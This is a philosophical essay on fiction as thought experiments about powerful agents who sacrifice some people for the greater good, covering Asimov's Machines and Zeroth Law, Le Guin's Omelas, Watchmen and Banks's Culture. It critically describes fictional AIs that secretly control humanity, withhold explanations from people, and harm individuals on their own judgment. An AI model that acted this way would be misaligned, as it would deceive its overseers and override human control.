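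Asimov's details are less reassuring than Calvin's summary. The canal is late because a cutting caved in, though nobody died, as far as the regional official can remember. The engineer, Francisco Villafranca, insisted that the Machine had given him a different answer the first time, but nobody believed him. If Calvin is right, he was probably telling the truth, which would mean the Machine risked killing people in a cave-in and let an honest man take the blame. Calvin's list leaves out a few thousand workers in Tientsin who lost their jobs for a while and had no known connection with the Society.

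Nobody could have consented to any of this, because the Machines keep it secret. When Byerley's staff asked one of them to account for the steel error, it answered, "The matter admits of no explanation." Calvin infers that there is an explanation but that knowing it would make people unhappier. The Machines' secret control is a much larger harm than Vrasayana's pay cut. On Pettit's view of freedom, everyone on Earth now lives under a master they can't check, and most don't know it.

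Calvin's theory is also hard to test, since a faulty Machine would make the same errors and might refuse to explain them too. She calls it a guess based on a lifetime's experience with robots. She allows that the Machines may be steering people towards a farming life or a caste society because that would be best for them. If so, almost nothing could count as evidence of a fault. Byerley finds this horrible, but Calvin suggests it may be wonderful. Deseret News points out that Asimov stops there and leaves readers to decide.

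### Harm to "humanity"

SF Encyclopedia's *Laws of Robotics* observes that the Machines break the First Law "for only very small values of 'harm'". In the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), Asimov turned their exception into the Zeroth Law, which overrides all the others and says that a robot may not injure humanity or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm. The First Law now protects a person only where that wouldn't violate the Zeroth Law. The Zeroth Law also drops Calvin's word "minimally", so it sets no limit on how badly a robot may treat someone for humanity's sake.

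Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, recounts an argument between Asimov's characters about the new law on harm to humanity. A roboticist objects that you can see whether you have injured a particular person, but you can't point to humanity. A robot answers that it can imagine detecting the hum of mental activity from everyone on Earth, and then from the whole galaxy. Detecting it would show that humanity was there, but not whether an act had helped or harmed it. A robot also complains that the First Law deals with individuals and certainties, and the new one with "vague groups and probabilities". Clarke replies that harm to individuals involves probabilities too, though he agrees that they are far harder to estimate for groups.

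He also distinguishes two meanings of "humanity". It can mean all the individual people, or something separate from them, as "the State" can be. If it means the people, harm to humanity is presumably some combination of harms to them, and a robot has to decide how to add those up. If it means something separate, humanity might flourish while most living people did badly. In the novel, the dying detective Elijah Baley compares humanity to a tapestry in which each life is a single thread, and tells a robot to keep its mind on the whole. The image makes sacrifice look easy because threads can't suffer.

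Suppose a robot decides only by the expected number of lives saved. With 3.3 billion people on Earth, killing one person for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving everyone else would save about 3.3 lives on average. A theory that was almost certainly false could then justify almost any killing, as in Pascal's mugging.

The robot Giskard acts on the Zeroth Law by letting a plot to make Earth slowly radioactive go ahead. He thinks it will drive people to settle the galaxy. According to Wikipedia's *R. Daneel Olivaw*, breaking the First Law destroys him because he can't be sure that he has helped humanity in the long run. His doubt is more appropriate than Calvin's confidence, but it doesn't help the people who have to leave Earth.

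### Omelas and the people who leave

In Ursula K. Le Guin's "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973), the powerful agent is a city. The people of Omelas are happy, free and intelligent. Their happiness depends on one child, whom they keep locked in a filthy cellar room, hungry and alone. Most of them learn this between the ages of 8 and 12. If anyone freed the child, or even spoke kindly to it, the city's prosperity and delight would end that day. Most people are angry for a while and then accept the arrangement. A few leave, each alone, and never come back.

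Le Guin took the idea from the philosopher William James, and her subtitle credits him. Ivan Karamazov's refusal is similar, but Le Guin said she had forgotten her Dostoevsky. In "The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life" (1891), James imagines millions of people who can be permanently happy if one "lost soul on the far-off edge of things" lives in lonely torture. He says we might be tempted, but we would immediately feel how hideous it would be to enjoy happiness on those terms. He takes this as evidence that some moral feelings don't come from calculations of usefulness. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Ursula Le Guin’s “The Ones who Walk Away from Omelas”* (2022), which discusses the story alongside utilitarianism and Kant's ethics, notes that James did not develop his example in as much detail as Le Guin does.

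James asks about the people who benefit from such a world, whereas Ivan asks whether anyone may build it. The citizens of Omelas inherited their world rather than building it, and the story is about what they should do next.

A utilitarian who accepts the terms will probably keep the child locked up. Someone who rejects most aggregation might do the same, because each citizen would lose nearly everything that makes life in the city good, and that loss may be large enough to count against the child's. The answer also depends on the baseline. Freeing the child harms thousands of people compared with the city as it is now, but if the baseline is an ordinary town, the city is harming the child to give its citizens extra happiness.

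The citizens tell themselves that the child is by now too damaged to enjoy freedom much. This may be true, but they caused the damage. If an agent could discount a victim's interests because of damage it had caused, it would have a reason to injure its victims before weighing their interests.

Readers disagree about the people who leave Omelas. *We Who Cannot Walk Away* (Ethika Politika, 2021) is by a teacher who begins an introductory ethics course with the story. The students say they would walk away, and the teacher argues that this doesn't solve the problem. Van de Warenburg, in an entry for a Utrecht University project on perpetrators, reads the story as a study of complicity and concludes that even those who leave can't escape responsibility. Sellar (2024), in *A Reading of "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas"*, rejects the common complaint that they abandon the fight against injustice.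 He thinks people who say this misunderstand Omelas, because Le Guin makes it neither a utopia nor a dystopia.

Other readers defend the people who stay. Firenze, in *‘[T]hey, Like the Child, Are Not Free’*, defends them by appealing to their character rather than to utilitarianism. Le Guin gives him some support when she writes that the citizens are gentle with their own children because they know about the suffering child. But that child might reasonably object to suffering for the sake of other people's characters.

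Leaving answers James's objection well. He found it hideous to enjoy happiness on such terms, and someone who leaves stops enjoying it. Leaving is also the only way to stop benefiting from the child's confinement without taking the city's happiness away from thousands of people. But the child wants to get out, and it is still locked up after a thousand people have left.

In Le Guin's "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", the citizens believe that their city's happiness depends on one child's misery. Le Guin never says who set these terms or how anyone knows that they are true. The citizens plainly ought to find out if they could do so safely, but the obvious test is to speak kindly to the child, and that would ruin the city if the belief were right. An agent that controlled the weather would have less excuse for taking such a belief on trust, because it would probably have other ways to test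 it.

### Ozymandias and Doctor Manhattan

*Watchmen* (1986–87), a comic written by Alan Moore and drawn by Dave Gibbons, is set in an alternative 1985 in which the United States and the Soviet Union are close to nuclear war. Adrian Veidt, a retired superhero known as Ozymandias, is extremely rich and reputed to be the cleverest man in the world. He secretly has a huge creature built and teleports it into New York, where it dies and kills about half the city. Both governments think aliens have attacked, and they make peace.

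Suppose three million people die, and a nuclear war would have killed all 4.8 billion people then alive. If $p$ is the chance that war would otherwise have come and $q$ is the chance that the plan prevents it, the expected number of people saved for each one killed is

$$\frac{4{,}800{,}000{,}000\,pq}{3{,}000{,}000}=1{,}600\,pq$$

If both chances are 80%, the ratio is 1,024, so the plan just passes a threshold of 1,000 to 1. At 75% each, the ratio falls to 900, below the threshold. Veidt would need an excellent forecast of what two frightened governments would do, and nobody had tried such a plan before.

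Veidt also helped cause the emergency. The main obstacle to his plan was Doctor Manhattan, who had almost unlimited power over matter. Manhattan worked for the American government and deterred the Soviets. Veidt secretly gave some of Manhattan's former associates cancer and let the world conclude that Manhattan had caused it. Manhattan left for Mars, and the Soviets invaded Afghanistan. Veidt believed that war was coming anyway, but an agent that removes a safeguard has a weaker claim that it had to act.

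The plan also leads to killings beyond the attack on New York. Veidt has already murdered the people who worked on the creature and another former hero who found out about it. When his old colleagues learn the truth, most agree to keep quiet, since the peace depends on the lie. Rorschach refuses, and Doctor Manhattan kills him. Anyone who had approved the plan by comparing three million deaths with 4.8 billion would have left out these additional deaths. They are few, but the killing had no obvious end, because anyone else who discovered the truth would have posed the same problem.

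Moore and Gibbons don't reveal whether the peace lasts. Veidt asks Manhattan whether he did the right thing in the end, and Manhattan replies that nothing ever ends. Rorschach has already mailed his journal to a newspaper, and in the last panel an editor's assistant is about to pick something from the pile that contains the journal.

Veidt cares about humanity and claims to have made himself feel every death, but Doctor Manhattan hardly cares at all. He was a physicist until an accident in 1959 destroyed his body. Since rebuilding it, he has experienced his past, present and future all at once. Early in the comic, he remarks that a living body and a dead one contain the same number of particles. In Vietnam, he watches the Comedian, another American agent, shoot a pregnant woman. When Manhattan protests, the Comedian points out that Manhattan could have turned the gun into steam but didn't.

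Manhattan usually excuses himself by saying he can't change a future he already sees. If he is right, he can't act differently, however strong he is, so he has the excuse of an agent with no alternatives. But he still acts for reasons. Knowing that you won't save someone doesn't give you a reason not to save them, just as remembering that you didn't save someone yesterday doesn't show that you had a good reason.

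In *Watchmen*, Doctor Manhattan's former partner Laurie persuades him to care about human life again, because he realizes how improbable her birth was. This is a strange reason, since the exact arrangement of pebbles on a beach is also very improbable. He also shows that an agent can value humanity highly and still give individuals little protection. When he returns to Earth, he agrees that Veidt's lie about an alien attack will preserve life, and he kills Rorschach to protect the lie.

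### A catastrophe in a good record

Iain M. Banks's novels about the Culture describe an interstellar society where nobody lacks anything and artificial intelligences called Minds run the ships and enormous artificial habitats. The Culture often interferes in poorer civilizations to make them freer, and it leaves the secret and unpleasant work to a section called Special Circumstances. In an interview with Strange Horizons, Banks says that from the start the Culture had to be able to prove with statistics, not just assert, that it was generally doing the right thing, even when it interfered without permission.

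*Look to Windward* (2000) is about a failed intervention. The Chelgrians, a species descended from predators, have a strict caste system. According to Publishers Weekly, Special Circumstances secretly tried to overthrow it and accidentally started a civil war that killed five billion Chelgrians. Classic SF with Andy Johnson puts the figure at four and a half billion, in about 50 days. *Look to Windward was published in 2000*, a page on Banks's website, quotes him as saying that the Culture already knew it could do this sort of thing and tried to do it with as few resources as possible. Banks says it isn't a good enough excuse that the Chelgrians were unusual in being predators with a caste system.

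A high success rate can hide a terrible policy. Suppose each successful intervention saves 10 million lives and a failure like this one kills 4.5 billion. One failure then cancels 450 successes, so an agency that succeeded 99 times out of 100 would do far more harm than good. The record might not show this for a long time. If one intervention in 200 fails, the agency does harm on average, but the chance that it gets through its first 100 interventions without a failure is

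$$0.995^{100}\approx 0.61$$

The Minds could reply that they use theory as well as past results, but the theory has to fit the case. Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog, attributes the failure to the Culture's neglect of "irrational" things such as religion.

A fair test of interference also needs some civilizations that the Culture leaves alone. *The Revolutionary Optimism of Iain M Banks Culture Novels* (2017) mentions that the Culture sometimes studies a planet and decides not to touch it, to see how it develops on its own. In the novella *The State of the Art*, that planet is Earth, where people go on dying of diseases that the Culture could cure, partly so that the Culture can learn what its help achieves elsewhere. This is uncomfortable, but without such comparisons the Culture couldn't offer the proof that Banks requires of it.

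Even an honest and favorable record is not a complete answer to the Chelgrians, because other civilizations received the benefits. The Culture didn't ask members of the lower castes whether they would accept a risky attempt to free them, though some might have agreed.

The Culture behaves better afterwards than Veidt does. Kirkus Reviews' review of *Look to Windward* notes that it admits to having fomented the war, and John Aegard's review in Strange Horizons describes its efforts to make amends. The Chelgrian leaders aren't satisfied, and they send Quilan, a soldier whose wife died in the war, to a habitat with about 50 billion inhabitants to exact what Lawyers, Guns & Money calls "a corresponding blood price". The inhabitants didn't plan the intervention, so his superiors are treating lives as interchangeable, much as a careless consequentialist would. The plot shows that the Culture was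 wrong if it thought such a weak civilization could never strike back.

The plot fails, and the Mind that runs the habitat chooses to die with Quilan. The claim in The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* that "no Mind ever harms a person" overlooks the Chelgrians and this Mind's own past. The Mind fought in an earlier war, and Banks singles out on his website the speech in which it describes what it is like to kill. The Mind's remorse makes it easier to like than the Machines, but doesn't show that its next forecast will be better.

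### What stories can be evidence for

Only Le Guin's agent knows for certain what its act will do, and that is because she says so:

| Work | What the agent knows | Its alternatives | Who loses and who gains | Consent | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Evitable Conflict" | Almost all economic data | Persuading opponents, or telling people openly | Opponents and some bystanders lose, and everyone may gain | None, because of secrecy | Whether Calvin is right |
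| Omelas | The terms, though not why they hold | Free the child, stay or leave | The child loses and the city gains | The citizens accept, but the child begs to be let out | Who set the terms, and where the leavers go |
| *Watchmen* | A forecast of war | Keeping Manhattan on Earth, or diplomacy | New York loses and everyone else may gain | None before, and a few agree to silence later | Whether the peace lasts |
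| *Look to Windward* | Records of past interventions | Slower or open pressure, or leaving the Chelgrians alone | The Chelgrians lose, when the lower castes should have gained | None | Whether interference is still justified |

Clarke treats Asimov's robot stories as thought experiments about a design. Fiction can be good evidence for this purpose. One story in which robots obey the three original laws and still take control is enough to refute the claim that those laws will always keep robots under human control. The story can be unlikely as long as it is coherent, which a reader can check by looking for a step the robots could not have taken.

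Stories are much worse evidence about how often something happens. We can't learn from *Look to Windward* that interventions usually fail, since Banks could have made the one in the book succeed. He says that many of the Culture stories are explicitly about how the Culture gets things wrong, and a novelist has good reason to choose the failures, because a series about successful reforms would be dull. Someone who knew the Culture only from the novels would probably think that it failed far more often than its statistics showed. Asimov's later novels, in which people do settle the galaxy, don't vindicate Giskard's gamble either, since Asimov chose that outcome.

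A story can also remind us of a consideration we left out. Villafranca loses his reputation as well as his job, and in *Watchmen* Rorschach is killed to protect a lie. A philosopher could have raised either point, but people considering a bare choice between one death and many often don't think about what happens afterward. Once we have noticed such a point, it no longer depends on the story. Anyone planning a secret sacrifice should ask what they will do to people who find out.

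An author can also hide a consideration. The comic gives Veidt a plan and a war but spends little time on whether an immensely rich man with his own television companies could have reduced the tension another way. In Omelas there is nothing to investigate and nobody to negotiate with. Readers can reject such terms, as Yudkowsky's man on the bridge rejects the philosopher's certainty, but then they are discussing a different case. That case is often more useful to a real agent, which has to find out what its options are.

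*Omelas Is Perfectly Misread* goes further and denies that Le Guin meant the bargain seriously. Her narrator keeps asking whether we believe in a happy city and brings in the child only when we don't. On this reading, the story is about our inability to accept a utopia without hidden suffering. This fits the narrator's questions well, but James's bargain doesn't depend on the city being plausible, and readers who would refuse it still have to explain why. Typebar Magazine's *Three Walks Back to Omelas on Suffering and Happiness* begins with its author encountering the story in a textbook for an undergraduate moral philosophy course, where readers can easily skip the narrator and go straight to the bargain.

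The author's choice of viewpoint may influence readers most. James puts his victim on the far-off edge of things, while Le Guin describes the child's sores and repeats what it says. The people who benefit from the child's suffering appear mostly as a crowd at a festival. *Watchmen* spends many pages on a man who sells newspapers on a New York street corner and a boy who reads comics beside him, and both die in the attack. If Veidt was right about the war, it would have killed them too, but readers see only the attack. By contrast, Asimov's story consists almost entirely of officials talking in comfortable rooms, and the Tientsin workers appear only as a number that one of them mentions.

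The Israeli donation study found that people respond more strongly to one sick child than to eight. If reading about a citizen whose daughter would die without the city's doctors changed our verdict on Omelas, that verdict would depend partly on whose story we had read. But we still shouldn't ignore the voice of the child who suffers for the city, as an agent that considered only totals would.
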